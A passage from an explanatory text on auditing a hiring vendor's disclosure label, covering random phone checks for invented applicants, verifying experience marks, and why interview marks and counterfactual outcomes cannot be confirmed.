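An auditor can use the FDA's method to check the selection rates. In the earlier example, the vendor adds eight invented applicants to group X to hide the difference between the groups. After the vendor has committed to the list, the auditor draws four of the 16 names at random and phones them. The chance that all four are real is 70 in 1,820, or about 4%. The auditor doesn't have to search for applicants the vendor left out, because those applicants would notice the omission themselves.

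The auditor can also check the experience marks with only a few calls. Raising someone's mark as a favour helps them only if it gets them onto the shortlist, so the auditor needs to call only the former employers of the four people on it. Those calls would expose an inflated mark like F's. If the vendor had instead lowered D's mark, D would see it and have good reason to complain.

The hiring label needs new checks for every vacancy, whereas a factory that keeps to its recipe can keep printing the same nutrition panel. The computing would take only seconds each time, but somebody would have to make the telephone calls again.

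There is no record to check an interview mark against. A second interviewer might have marked E high enough to take D's place, and nobody could prove either interviewer wrong. The label's last line is even harder to confirm, because the employer can later see how well the people it hired do the job but can never find out how H would have done.
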